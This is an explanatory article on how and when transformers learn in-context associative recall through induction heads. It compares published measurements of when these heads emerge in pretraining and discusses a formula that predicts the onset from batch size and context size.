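# When and in what order transformers learn to recall associations from their context

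## What is in-context associative recall, and how is it tracked during training?

A transformer is the type of neural network underneath ChatGPT, Claude and most other current language models. In-context associative recall is one of the simplest things such a network learns to do with its input. It reads a pairing once and, when the first half comes up again, supplies the second half, even if the pairing never occurred in training. *On the Power of Convolution Augmented Transformer* (2024) has an example short enough to check by eye. The input is

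> a 2 c 1 a

and the right continuation is 2, because 2 came after a the last time. The letters are keys, the digits are values, and the a at the end is the cue, the repeated item that tells the model which earlier pairing to recall. In the next input a might go with 9. Memorising the training data is therefore no help, since the answer exists only in the input at hand.

A transformer with random starting weights cannot recall associations from its context. It learns to during training, often rather abruptly, and researchers want to know when this happens and what comes before and after it. The timing they report depends a good deal on which test they ran, which quantity they plotted and how often the model was saved.

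### Recall from the input and recall from the weights

A model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" gets the answer from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, associates this kind of factual retrieval with the multi-layer perceptrons, the parts of a transformer that process each position on its own. Attention moves information between positions. In ordinary text, the weights and the context can both supply the same answer. If "Tim Rice" has appeared earlier and the text now reads "Tim", the model might produce "Rice" from the input or from general knowledge about lyricists, and the output alone doesn't show which. Most tests of recall therefore use random pairings.

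Associative recall is narrower than in-context learning in either of the two senses that *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes. The first is few-shot learning, where the prompt contains several worked examples of a task and the model does the next one. The second is the general tendency of later tokens in a text to be easier to predict than early ones, because more context precedes them. *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?* (2024) places associative recall outside in-context learning proper but calls the two highly related.

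Researchers still dispute how much of in-context learning comes down to recall. Olsson and colleagues had causal evidence that the attention heads behind recall account for most in-context learning in small attention-only models, but only correlational evidence for large models. Yin and Steinhardt later attributed few-shot learning to a different set of heads, as cited in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025). In-context learning therefore does not necessarily emerge at the same point in training as recall.

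### How a trained transformer does it

A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model whose design many of these experiments reuse, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. During training, the model reads a stretch of text and, at every position, gives each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. Each update changes the weights slightly to lower the loss on one batch of sequences. Training includes no labeled pairings or explicit recall task, and recall lowers the loss only because text repeats itself.

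Each position carries a running vector of numbers, and each layer of the network reads these vectors and adds something to them. An attention head is the unit in a layer that lets one position draw on others. From the vector at the current position $t$ it computes a query $q_t$, and from the vector at each position $s$ up to $t$ it computes a key $k_s$. It then turns the match between query and keys into weights that sum to one:

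$$\alpha_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{r \le t}\exp(q_t \cdot k_r/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in each query and key vector. The head copies a weighted mix of information from those positions into position $t$.

Two such heads, in different layers, are enough for recall. Write the pattern as [A][B] … [A] → [B]. In the earlier layer a previous-token head writes into each position which token came just before it. In the later layer an induction head compares the current token with all those notes, attends to the position where the note matches, and raises the model's score for the token at that position. For the string above, the notes are these:

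| Position | Token | Note: the token before | Does the note match the cue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | none | no |
| 2 | 2 | a | yes |
| 3 | c | 2 | no |
| 4 | 1 | c | no |
| 5 (cue) | a | 1 | no |

The induction head at position 5 attends to position 2 and copies the token there, a 2. The search does not depend on which token is at position 2. That token affects only the output, so the rule works for any A and any B. A stored table of which token tends to follow which could not do that. Together, the two heads form the induction circuit.

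One ordinary layer is not enough because the search needs each position to carry a note of the token before it. A head in the first layer computes each key only from the token at that position, so the key at position 2 reflects the 2 but not the a before it. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) shows that a one-layer transformer cannot solve the task unless it is exponentially larger than a two-layer transformer needs to be. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) states that no single-layer transformer can solve it for sequences of $N$ tokens if the transformer's size is fixed or grows more slowly than $N$.

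Olsson and colleagues also built models in which each head blends the key at a position with the key one position earlier, $k'_j = \lambda k_j + (1-\lambda)k_{j-1}$, with a trainable proportion $\lambda$. This gives the head information about the preceding token without help from an earlier layer. One-layer models of this kind did acquire the in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models never develop, which is good evidence that ordinary ones fail because they lack this information.

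To test how closely trained heads follow the recipe, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research replaced the attention of heads in two-layer models with idealised versions, in a replication that Olsson and colleagues published with their own results. Exact attention to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss difference caused by removing the previous-token head. For the induction head, a simple rule (attend to the first token and to exact matches) recovered about 65%, and letting it match on two preceding tokens recovered another 10%. So the previous-token head does almost exactly what its name suggests, but the induction head is less exact than the table suggests. There is also evidence that GPT-2 uses a second route, in which the earlier head looks up the position of the cue's last occurrence and the later head attends one place further on. The details are more complicated in large models,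 and most research identifies induction heads by their behaviour on a test string rather than by their wiring.

### The tests

The simplest test sequence is a run of random tokens, repeated. Random tokens prevent an attention head from scoring well by copying any earlier token that would plausibly fit, as it could on real prose. Olsson and colleagues used four copies of a 25-token run. Aoyama and colleagues used two copies of a 50-token run, or a shorter run where the model's context could not hold both copies. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) used a sparser version, with 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens and one pair per sequence. Each sequence contains filler, then A and B, then more filler, then A again.

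Key–value lists like the worked example are the standard task for small models trained from scratch. In the older form, a list of pairs ends with a single query. This turned out to be too easy. *Zoology* (2023) reports that gated convolutions, a family of architectures without standard attention, solved it perfectly at most lengths but fell behind attention at recall in real text. It attributes this gap to real text requiring many recalls in one pass, at scattered positions. Multi-query associative recall (MQAR) therefore places many queries at different positions in each sequence. In the notation of *ZeroS* (2026), the model must output $x_{j+1}$ whenever a token $x_i$ equals a key that appeared earlier at position $j$.

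In the usual layout, as *Revealing and Mitigating the Local Pattern Shortcuts of Mamba* (2024) describes it, all the pairs come first and the queries follow at random positions among padding tokens. The difficulty then depends on a few settings, such as vocabulary size, sequence length and the number of pairs. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) uses a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, half of them keys and half values, with sequences six times as long as the number of pairs, and tracks accuracy during training at 48 and 64 pairs. Its models use linear attention, which needs less computation than the attention described above. The variants with built-in memory decay learned more slowly and only gradually approached the others, so architecture alone can change when a model learns the same recall task.

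Needle-in-a-haystack tests hide the pairing in a long natural text. *HLA* (2026) plants up to eight sentences in book chapters, each giving a code for a name such as HARBOR, and asks for one of the codes at the end. The other planted sentences serve as competitors. *HLA* labels this task MQAR even though each input has a single query, so the label doesn't reliably identify the task. The query is worded differently from the planted sentence, and the value need not come straight after the key, so the task fits the pattern [A][B] … [A] → [B] only loosely. The heads that copy needles out of long documents have a separate name, retrieval heads.

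### The measures

Take a random sequence of $n$ tokens and repeat it, so that positions $n+1$ to $2n$ hold the second copy. At position $i$ in that copy, the earlier occurrence of the same token is at $i-n$, and the token that followed it is at $i-n+1$. The prefix-matching score of a head $h$ is the average attention it pays to that following token:

$$\text{PS}(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n}\alpha^{h}_{i,\;i-n+1}$$

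A score near 1 means the head puts nearly all its attention where an induction head should, but it doesn't measure what the head then outputs. Olsson and colleagues therefore also required an induction head to copy, meaning that its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to. In their models with more than 16 layers, this condition ruled out a few heads that matched prefixes well but had negative copying scores.

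Prefix matching and copying are properties of single heads. Two further measures, which Aoyama and colleagues define on the same test, concern the output of the whole model:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n}\mathbb{1}\left[\hat{x}_i = x_i\right] \qquad\quad \text{mean rank} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n}\operatorname{rank}(x_i)$$

Here $\hat{x}_i$ is the token to which the model gives the highest probability at position $i$, and $\operatorname{rank}(x_i)$ is the place of the right token when the whole vocabulary stands in order of probability, with 1 the best. (Perfect accuracy is out of reach except by luck. Nothing has repeated yet when the model must predict the first token of the second copy.)

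The in-context learning score of Olsson and colleagues needs no special test string. It is the loss at the 500th token of ordinary text minus the loss at the 50th:

$$\text{ICL score} = L_{500} - L_{50}$$

Context lowers the loss, so the score is negative, and a more negative value means more benefit from context. One passage of their paper reverses the subtraction, which can confuse anyone comparing plots. The subtraction removes much of what is unrelated to context, such as the model's general competence on short texts, but the score still doesn't separate recall from other uses of context.

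The score also leaves out any advantage a model already has at token 50, because that advantage cancels out. After the transition, a tiny two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters had about the same score. The large model was better at every position, but it gained most of its advantage within the first ten tokens. A flat score late in training is therefore weak evidence that nothing is changing inside the model.

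### Why the date depends on the measure

Aoyama and colleagues plotted several of these quantities for one GPT-2-style model of 125 million parameters. The mean rank, the best head's prefix-matching score and a related measure of copying all changed sharply at about the same time, and accuracy rose slightly later. At least part of that lag arises because accuracy counts a prediction only when the right token ranks first. The right token can climb from last place, rank 50,257, to rank 2 without changing accuracy. A researcher who plots only accuracy will date recall too late and will probably think it emerged more suddenly than it did.

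Schaeffer and colleagues claimed in 2023 that many apparently sudden abilities of language models are artefacts of all-or-nothing measures. Barez and colleagues agree that this explains some cases but not all, since continuous measures also show sharp transitions. Recall seems to be one of the exceptions, because the prefix-matching score is continuous and also changes sharply.

Even with a fixed measure, the date of emergence depends on which point on the curve is chosen. Aoyama and colleagues fit a piecewise-linear function to the prefix-matching curve and take the first bend, where the rise starts, as the emergence point. Xu compares a head's attention to the target with its attention to other positions and counts the head as part of the induction circuit once the ratio exceeds 50. On the same run, a threshold like that will generally give a later date than the first bend. The order in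 which two runs reach emergence can also depend on whether training is measured in updates or tokens. The number of training tokens equals the number of updates times the batch size times the context size (the length of one training sequence), so runs with different batch sizes can have opposite orders under the two measures.

### What the saved checkpoints allow

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at one point in its training, so researchers can date an event only to within the gap between two checkpoints. Olsson and colleagues, who first observed induction heads forming, saved their small models every 50 updates, or about every 50 million tokens. For their large models they had 15 checkpoints or fewer, each at twice the update count of the one before. One was at 2.15 billion tokens, and for most of the models the next was at about 4.3 billion. They acknowledge that two changes happening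 together is weaker evidence when there are only 15 points in time to compare. Aoyama and colleagues trained their own models for a billion tokens and saved 30 checkpoints, spaced more closely near the start, with two in the first half-million tokens, then one every million up to 10 million, and wider gaps after that.

Anyone who studies a public model has to take the checkpoints its makers released. Xu lists the earliest for three models with about a billion active parameters each:

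| Model | First public checkpoint (training tokens) | Share of the full training run |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | about 2 million | 0.0007% |
| OLMo 1B | 2 billion | 0.07% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 20 billion | 0.4% |

Earlier studies place the formation of induction heads somewhere between 64 million and 3 billion tokens into training. Pythia's checkpoints start well before that range, OLMo's start near its upper end, and OLMoE's start long after it. Aoyama and colleagues put the first OLMo checkpoint at 4 billion tokens, probably referring to a larger OLMo model, and consider it likely too late to be useful. Xu dates OLMoE's induction heads to 20 billion tokens, but that is the first available checkpoint, so the heads may have formed earlier.

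In Pythia's earliest checkpoints, some attention values are too small for 16-bit arithmetic to represent, so Xu had to use 32-bit numbers to get meaningful ratios.

### Three meanings of "order"

Scoring individual heads at successive checkpoints of one training run can show the order in which parts of the circuit form, for example whether the previous-token head forms before the induction head. Testing the model's output can show the order in which abilities appear, such as whether the model predicts from plain token frequencies before it recalls anything from a cue. Neither kind of evidence can replace the other. Barez and colleagues stress that a model's behaviour and its internals need not change at the same time or equally sharply, so a mechanism can develop gradually even when the ability it supports appears suddenly.

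A separate question is whether models learn to use nearby context before distant context. The most common test, in which a sequence of 50 random tokens appears twice, can't be used to measure this because every answer lies the same distance back. Measuring it requires a test that varies the recall distance, which is the number of tokens between the stored pairing and the place where the model must recall it. Key–value lists with scattered queries do this, but accuracy must be reported separately for each distance instead of averaged.

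Comparing models trained on short and long sequences is also an imperfect substitute. Aoyama and colleagues point out that a longer context puts more tokens into each update and, in natural text, more repeated pairs, both of which seem to help recall develop. A longer context also moves the cue further from its pairing and adds distractors, which makes recall harder.

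## When does recall appear in language-model pretraining?

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict ordinary text, often over hundreds of billions of tokens or more. Recall usually appears very early in this stage. In most of the models that researchers have followed closely, it starts to develop after one or two billion tokens and is largely in place a few billion later. Published figures for when recall appears range from below 100 million tokens to above 20 billion. Differences in how recall was measured explain much of that range, but not all of it.

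### The bump in the loss curve

Olsson and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, followed 34 transformers through training, with one run per model. The small models had one to six layers, with or without multi-layer perceptrons, and trained on about 10 billion tokens each. The full-scale models had between 13 million and 13 billion parameters. All the models trained on 8,192-token sequences, mostly from web pages and books, and no text was repeated within a run.

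In the models with more than one layer, context helped little at first. The loss at token 500 was less than 0.15 nats (units of loss measured with the natural logarithm) below the loss at token 50. Within a short stretch of training, this gap grew to about 0.4 nats, where it stayed for the rest of the run. Over three quarters of the final benefit appeared during that stretch, as did heads with high prefix-matching scores. A gap of 0.4 nats means that the model assigns the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, on a geometric average.

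The same stretch is visible in the ordinary loss curve. Loss normally falls steeply at first and then more and more slowly, but here the curve briefly steepened again. This produced a small bump, the only place where the curve was not convex. Even a small bump is notable because the loss averages over so many different tokens that learning most individual skills, such as arithmetic, would not visibly change it. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, had no bump.

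Olsson and colleagues compared a model's predictions before and after the transition on the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book. The name "Dursley" takes several tokens, and the later model was much better at completing it once it had appeared. But the later model was worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before and the model predicted it again. This error is good evidence for copying, because a general improvement in English would not make a new name harder to predict.

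In the paper's main account, the transition happens between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, but in its details on the small models, it happens between 1 and 3 billion. Batch size can't explain the difference, since both series of models used about a million tokens per update at that point. If the later window is based on the full-scale models, the wide gap between their snapshots might explain it, because a transition from 2.2 to 3 billion tokens would look much the same as one from 2.2 to 4 billion.

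Olsson and colleagues also checked whether a scheduled change in the training settings had triggered the transition. They lowered the weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small, at about 5 billion tokens, which was too late to affect the transition in the small models. The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, rose gradually over the first 1.5 billion tokens. This warm-up ended within the small models' transition window, so it may have affected the timing even if it didn't cause the transition. The order of the training text may also have mattered, because all models trained on a given dataset saw the same examples in the same order. But small models trained only on books went through the same kind of transition, so the web text was not essential.

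### Did induction heads cause the jump?

Induction heads and the benefit from context might have appeared together because both depend on something else. Olsson and colleagues raise the possibility that a model first learns to combine heads in different layers at this point, and that induction is only one of several mechanisms this makes available. They ran two kinds of experiment to get evidence beyond the coincidence in timing.

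The ablations removed one attention head at a time and measured how the in-context learning score changed, using 10,000 text examples at each snapshot. In the small attention-only models, almost all the benefit from context depended on induction heads, from the start of the transition to the end of training. For most other heads, removal increased the score, because a damaged model is worse at predicting some tokens from general knowledge, which leaves more for the context to contribute.

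The ablations are harder to interpret in small models with multi-layer perceptrons, because the effects of individual heads no longer simply add up and removing a head may disrupt a later layer even if that head played no real part in the task. Removing one induction head in the six-layer model had the opposite effect from removing the others, which Olsson and colleagues could not explain. They did not run a full set of ablations on the full-scale models, where the compute required grows faster than the number of parameters.

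The other experiment used the models with blended keys, which Olsson and colleagues call "smeared key" models. Blending the keys let a one-layer model go through the transition and made the transition come earlier in a two-layer model. This is better evidence about timing than an ablation, because it changes how easily the circuit can form during training. It doesn't completely single out induction, since any other mechanism that needs the preceding token would also benefit. Olsson and colleagues trained smeared-key models with only one or two layers, and ran full ablations only on models with up to six.

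A later paper, *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025), changed the training objective but not the architecture. Its training method, HAPAX, removes from the loss every position where induction could have predicted the token, so the model gets no direct reward for copying. The abrupt transitions disappeared, and prefix-matching scores were lower, though not zero. This fits the idea that repeated text drives the transition, but it also means that some prefix matching can develop without a direct reward for copying.

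Part of what remains may come from the random starting weights. The HAPAX experiments took the output of a layer containing previous-token heads, at update 5,000 of an ordinary run, and inserted it into an untrained model. This raised the highest prefix-matching score among the untrained heads from 0.076 to 0.122. A mature induction head scores far higher, but some heads seem to start with a slight tendency to attend to the right position.

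### Word lists in the Pythia models

The in-context learning score covers every use of context, so researchers needed a more direct test of recall for models of realistic size. In *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale*, Armeni, Pranjić and Pollak (2024) ran such a test on Pythia, a family of open models released with their checkpoints. They used a short story in which Mary reads a list of three nouns, such as "patience, notion, movie", takes a coffee break and then reads the list again. The combination of nouns is arbitrary and unlikely to have occurred in training, so a model that predicts them the second time must be using the first list.

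For each noun, the measure compares the loss on its second appearance with the loss on its first:

$$L^r = 1 - \frac{\text{loss on second appearance}}{\text{loss on first appearance}}$$

Armeni and colleagues average the ratio over the three nouns in a list and call the result the repeat loss change. Zero means that the first list did not help, and 100% means perfect recall. Suppose a noun has a loss of 12 bits the first time, a probability of 1 in 4,096. With a repeat loss change of 95%, the loss falls to 0.6 bits, a probability of about 66%. At 80%, the loss is 2.4 bits and the probability is only about 19%, so small differences in repeat loss change near 100% can mean large differences in probability.

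The test had 230 versions of the story, with each noun appearing in every position of its list. Armeni and colleagues ran it on eight models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, at 18 checkpoints each. In general, the repeat loss change began to rise after about 1 billion tokens, 0.3% of the training run. In the six larger models, it levelled off at about 4 billion tokens and ended close to 100%. In the two smallest, with 14 and 31 million parameters, it did not level off until about 20 billion tokens and ended at about 80%. Recall then stayed stable in all eight models until training ended at 300 billion tokens.

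In a control condition where the second list contained unrelated nouns, the loss changed by less than 10%. This rules out the explanation that any noun gets easier to predict late in the story.

This task is a little harder than the bare rule [A][B] … [A] → [B]. A comma comes before both "notion" and "movie", so a head that matches only the preceding token can't tell which noun should come next. The model has to use the noun before the comma too. The first noun is a different case because nothing yet shows that the second list will repeat the first. In the fully trained 70-million-parameter model, the repeat loss change was 62% on the first noun and 95% on the last. An average over the list mixes these cases, so the point where it plateaus isn't necessarily when the simplest form of recall is complete.

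Armeni and colleagues then repeated the test with nouns that people had rated as very concrete, such as "whisky", or very abstract, such as "spirituality". Around the transition, between 1 and 2 billion tokens, the repeat loss change was 7–17% greater for concrete nouns. By the end of training, this advantage had nearly vanished in the larger models and shrunk to 2–6% in the three smallest. An ideal induction circuit would treat all tokens alike. Armeni and colleagues speculate, but did not test, that concrete nouns occur in narrower, more predictable contexts, where repetition is more likely, and that models learn to use this before their recall becomes general. Researchers who test with concrete nouns may date recall slightly earlier than those who test with abstract nouns.

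They also compared the growth of recall with scores on 65 benchmark tasks, using 27 checkpoints from each of six Pythia models. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the rank correlation was about 0.95 for four benchmarks: LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage), PiQA (physical common sense), SciQ and the easier part of ARC (both science questions). These correlations are weaker evidence of a connection than they appear to be, because 11 of the 27 checkpoints come from roughly the first billion tokens, when recall had barely begun. Any ability that is missing in those checkpoints and improves later will produce a high correlation, whether or not it uses recall.

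Recall is still plausibly linked to performance on multiple-choice questions, because a model has to retrieve the right option from the context when the options are in the prompt. Armeni and colleagues consider this retrieval necessary but not sufficient. Consistent with this, their models that recalled the word lists almost perfectly still did badly on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, and on the harder part of ARC.

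The main weakness of the design is that it uses only one story, in English, about lists of nouns. The transition is so large that it would probably appear with other wording too, though perhaps not at exactly the same checkpoint.

### Later dates side by side

Several groups have since measured when the induction heads themselves emerge in the Pythia models. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) identified the heads involved in two tasks and added up their induction scores at each checkpoint. One task is to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In most models, the induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens of training. The heads that copy the correct name into the answer emerged between 2 and 8 billion tokens, as or just before the models became able to do the task. The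 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models learned the name task at about the same pace as the 160-million-parameter model, and more slowly than the sizes in between.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, averaged the induction scores of the top 2% of heads and found that the average rose sharply around update 1,000. Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, reports that the circuit forms in two Pythia models at 1 to 4 billion tokens. The table lists these timings with those from Xu and from the small models that Aoyama and colleagues trained.

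| Source | Models | Measure | Checkpoint spacing | Tokens at onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aoyama and colleagues | GPT-2 style, 50M–350M parameters | First bend in the prefix-matching curve | 30 within 1 billion tokens | Under 1 billion |
| Olsson and colleagues | Small, 2–6 layers | In-context learning score and prefix matching | Every 50 million tokens | 1–3 billion (whole transition) |
| Olsson and colleagues | Full-scale, 13M–13B | The same | Doubling: 1.1, 2.1, then usually 4.3 billion | 2.5–5 billion (whole transition) |
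| Armeni and colleagues | Pythia 14M–12B | Loss on repeated nouns | 0.5, 1.1, 2.1, 4.2 billion | About 1 billion |
| Tigges and colleagues | Pythia 70M–2.8B | Summed induction scores of heads used in two tasks | 0.5, 1.1, 2.1, 4.2 billion | Soon after 2 billion |
| Yin and Steinhardt | Pythia 70M–6.9B | Mean induction score of the top 2% of heads | 8 over the whole run | About 2.1 billion |
| Li | Pythia 160M and 410M | Attention scores of individual heads | 22 over the whole run | 1–4 billion (whole transition) |
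| Xu | Pythia 1B | Three heads above a threshold of 50 | 1.1, then 6.3 billion | About 6 billion |
| Xu | OLMo 1B | The same | 2, 10, 23 billion | 23 billion |
| Xu | OLMoE 1B-7B | The same | First checkpoint at 20 billion | 20 billion or earlier |

### Why the dates differ

Some of the dates mark the start of the change and others mark its end. In Armeni and colleagues' results, recall first rises at 1 billion tokens and plateaus at 4 billion, or at 20 billion in the two smallest models. Their abstract gives about 1% of training, or 3 billion tokens, which is consistent with these figures because it falls in the middle of the rise.

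Widely spaced checkpoints account for much of the remaining disagreement about Pythia. Its makers saved the models at updates 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then at 1,000 and every 1,000 updates after that. Each update processes 2.1 million tokens, so there is no public checkpoint between 1.07 and 2.10 billion tokens. "About 1 billion", "about 2.1 billion" and "soon after 2 billion" could all describe a single event inside that gap. These estimates are also repeated measurements of one family of models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five separate training projects would be.

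Xu's figure of 6 billion tokens for Pythia 1B clearly shows the same problem. The head that ends up strongest attended to the target only 3.9 times as much as to other positions at 1.07 billion tokens, and 172 times as much at 6.3 billion, the next checkpoint in that series. But Xu also looked at update 1,000 (2.1 billion tokens) for a separate check on the threshold, and the best head in the model already had a ratio of 125 there. At least one head had therefore passed the threshold of 50 by then, but it is unknown when the third did.

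Requiring three heads can make the date considerably later. OLMo 1B had two heads above the threshold at 10 billion tokens and reached three only at 23 billion. Its final circuit has three heads, so for this model the criterion comes close to measuring when the circuit was complete.

The answer also depends on which event researchers measure. In Yin and Steinhardt's data, few-shot accuracy starts to improve at about the same time as induction heads appear, but the heads they consider more important for few-shot accuracy emerge at around update 16,000, or 34 billion tokens. Dating "in-context learning" by those heads places it more than ten times as late in training as recall.

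Batch size explains most of the very early dates. A model trained with small batches needs more updates before induction heads form but far fewer tokens, because each update uses so little text. One model in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (Aoyama et al., 2025) was trained on 2,048 tokens per update (16 sequences of 128 tokens), while Pythia was trained on 1,024 times as many. Aoyama and colleagues found that a formula containing only batch size and context size closely predicts the onset. They also cite earlier experiments with different batch sizes, in which the onset ranged from 64 million to 2 billion tokens.

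### Differences without a good explanation

The same formula is less accurate for the small models from 2022. For their long sequences and about a million tokens per update, it gives an onset near 0.4 billion tokens, but Olsson and colleagues saw the transition start at about 1 billion. The slow warm-up of the learning rate may have delayed the transition, and the models' different vocabulary and training text may also have contributed. No experiment has separated these possibilities.

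OLMo 1B was also slower than Pythia 1B to develop heads above Xu's threshold. It had two at 10 billion tokens, whereas Pythia had at least five by about 6 billion. The measurements don't fully explain this difference. Both models trained on about 2 million tokens per update, so the size of the update can't be the reason. Their training text and several details of their architectures differed, but two models are too few to tell which of these mattered.

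It is also unclear why the two smallest Pythia models needed about 20 billion tokens to reach their plateau. Limited capacity is the obvious possibility. Aoyama and colleagues found no effect of model size on the onset, but their smallest model had 50 million parameters, and the onset may behave differently from the rest of the curve.

Random initialization probably has only a small effect on when recall appears. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) compared runs of the 14-million-parameter Pythia model with different random seeds and found that previous-token heads emerged at roughly similar checkpoints in each. These heads are only half of the circuit, and the result comes from one very small model, but it makes chance an unlikely explanation for gaps of several billion tokens.

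## Can the time of appearance be predicted from the training set-up and the data?

For models with about 50 million parameters or more, batch size and context size together predict fairly well when induction heads start to form. The training text determines whether they form at all and how fast they strengthen, but it is less clear whether the text also affects when they start.

### A formula for the onset

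The formula comes from Aoyama and colleagues' 2026 paper at ICML, a machine-learning conference. They trained GPT-2-style models on a billion tokens of English web text from the CC-100 corpus. Most of the models had two layers and 50 million parameters, and the others had 12 layers and 125 million parameters or 24 layers and 350 million. In one series of runs, they held the context size at 1,024 tokens and varied the batch size from 4 to 512 sequences. In another, they held the batch size at 16 and varied the context size from 4 to 2,048 tokens.

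They fit three straight segments to each run's prefix-matching curve, for the flat start, the steep rise and the plateau, and took the first bend as the emergence point. The later of the 30 checkpoints are 100 million tokens apart, so the estimate is rough for runs where the bend comes late.

They then added six Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and fit a regression to the 35 models in which induction heads had formed. With $B$ for batch size and $C$ for context size, the number of updates at onset is

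$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

Each update processes $BC$ tokens, so the number of tokens at onset is

$$N = e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

The constant $e^{13.26}$ is about 574,000. For Pythia, with $B = 1024$ and $C = 2048$, this gives

$$N \approx 574{,}000 \times 78.8 \times 18.1 \approx 0.82 \text{ billion tokens}$$

or about 390 updates. For a small run with $B = 16$ and $C = 128$, it gives

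$$N \approx 574{,}000 \times 5.74 \times 6.32 \approx 21 \text{ million tokens}$$

or about 10,000 updates. Pythia therefore needs about 40 times as many tokens as the small run but only a twenty-sixth as many updates.

The reason is that an update computed from more tokens helps more, but less than in proportion to the number of tokens. The exponents in the first formula would both be 0 if only the number of updates mattered, and 1 if only the number of tokens mattered. The fitted values lie in between, so doubling the batch size reduces the updates needed by 23% but raises the tokens needed by 55%. Each update uses the gradient, the direction in which to change the model's weights, averaged over all the sequences in a batch. A larger batch makes this average less noisy, but it still produces only one update, and each additional sequence improves the average by less. In these experiments,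 the onset hardly moved once the batch size exceeded 128.

Doubling the context size has a stronger effect, with recall appearing after 35% fewer updates but 30% more tokens. A likely reason is that longer stretches of text also contain more repeated pairs.

### How accurate is it?

Across the 35 models, the predicted and observed numbers of tokens have a correlation of .986. This somewhat overstates the formula's accuracy, because both numbers include the tokens per update as a factor, and that ranges from about 500 to 2 million. When Aoyama and colleagues tried the harder task of predicting the number of updates for models left out of the fit, the formula explained 77% to 93% of the variance, depending on which models they left out. That is still impressive for a formula with two inputs.

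They also repeated six set-ups with two more random seeds each. The standard deviation between seeds was 16% or less, so the seed made little difference. The table compares the averages with the formula's predictions.

| Batch size | Context size | Updates at onset, observed | Updates at onset, formula | Tokens at onset, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 20,300 | 15,600 | 21 million |
| 16 | 256 | 6,700 | 6,600 | 28 million |
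| 16 | 1,024 | 3,200 | 2,800 | 53 million |
| 16 | 2,048 | 2,900 | 1,800 | 94 million |
| 128 | 1,024 | 970 | 1,300 | 127 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 780 | 426 million |

The largest error is at a context size of 2,048, where the onset came almost 60% later than predicted. According to the formula, doubling the context size from 1,024 should have reduced the number of updates before onset by 35%, but it reduced it by only about 11%. The benefit of larger batches also shrinks faster than the formula implies. Increasing the batch size from 128 to 512 sequences reduced the number of updates by 16% instead of 40%. A single power law is probably too simple at the upper end of both ranges.

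Very long contexts may even delay the onset. Aoyama and colleagues saw a possible reversal in runs with contexts of up to 4,096 tokens, though they aren't sure it is systematic. They tentatively suggest that the benefits of more text per update level off, while finding the right pairing keeps getting harder. Experiments on artificial tasks support the second part of this explanation. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that a longer context slows the emergence of induction heads, the opposite of the result for ordinary text. Such a delay, if real, might help explain why Olsson and colleagues' small models, trained on 8,192-token sequences, made the transition later than the formula predicts.

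The formula also leaves out the learning rate, which was the same in all the GPT-2-style runs, and the vocabulary size, which probably affects the timing. The formula is therefore safest to use for models trained in a broadly similar way.

Its constants also depend on the measure. When onset is measured by accuracy instead of prefix matching, the exponents are 0.59 for batch size and 0.80 for context size, and the constant is larger. This moves the predicted onset only from about 390 to 450 updates for Pythia, but from 10,000 to about 48,000 for the small run. The fivefold gap is surprising, because Aoyama and colleagues describe accuracy as rising only slightly later in a run with exactly that set-up. The accuracy version may be less reliable for small updates.

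Accuracy can also be misleading at the other extreme. With a batch size of 512, a billion tokens amount to only about 1,900 updates. The mean rank of the right token improves abruptly during that run, so the model had begun to recall, although judging by accuracy alone it never learned to.

An earlier onset doesn't necessarily mean better training. Aoyama and colleagues compared the models' final loss on held-out text, using a context of 64 tokens for every model. The loss fell as the batch size increased to 64, then rose at larger batch sizes, even though the onset kept moving to earlier updates. With a fixed number of training tokens, very large batches leave too few updates for everything else the model has to learn.

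### What moves the onset and what changes the slope

Two runs can start to form induction heads at the same update and still differ in how fast the heads strengthen. Aoyama and colleagues therefore measured the slope of the second segment separately from the bend. Changing the batch size moved the bend but had no clear effect on the slope. A shorter context gave a later bend and a shallower slope.

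No induction heads formed at context sizes of 4, 8 and 16. Some scores looked high only because a head attending over four tokens gives each of them a quarter of its attention on average. In simulations of random attention, a score had to reach 0.72 at a context size of 4, and 0.16 at a context size of 16, to be distinguishable from chance at the 1% level. Induction heads probably failed to form because more than 95% of sequences this short contain no repeated pair, so copying is almost never useful.

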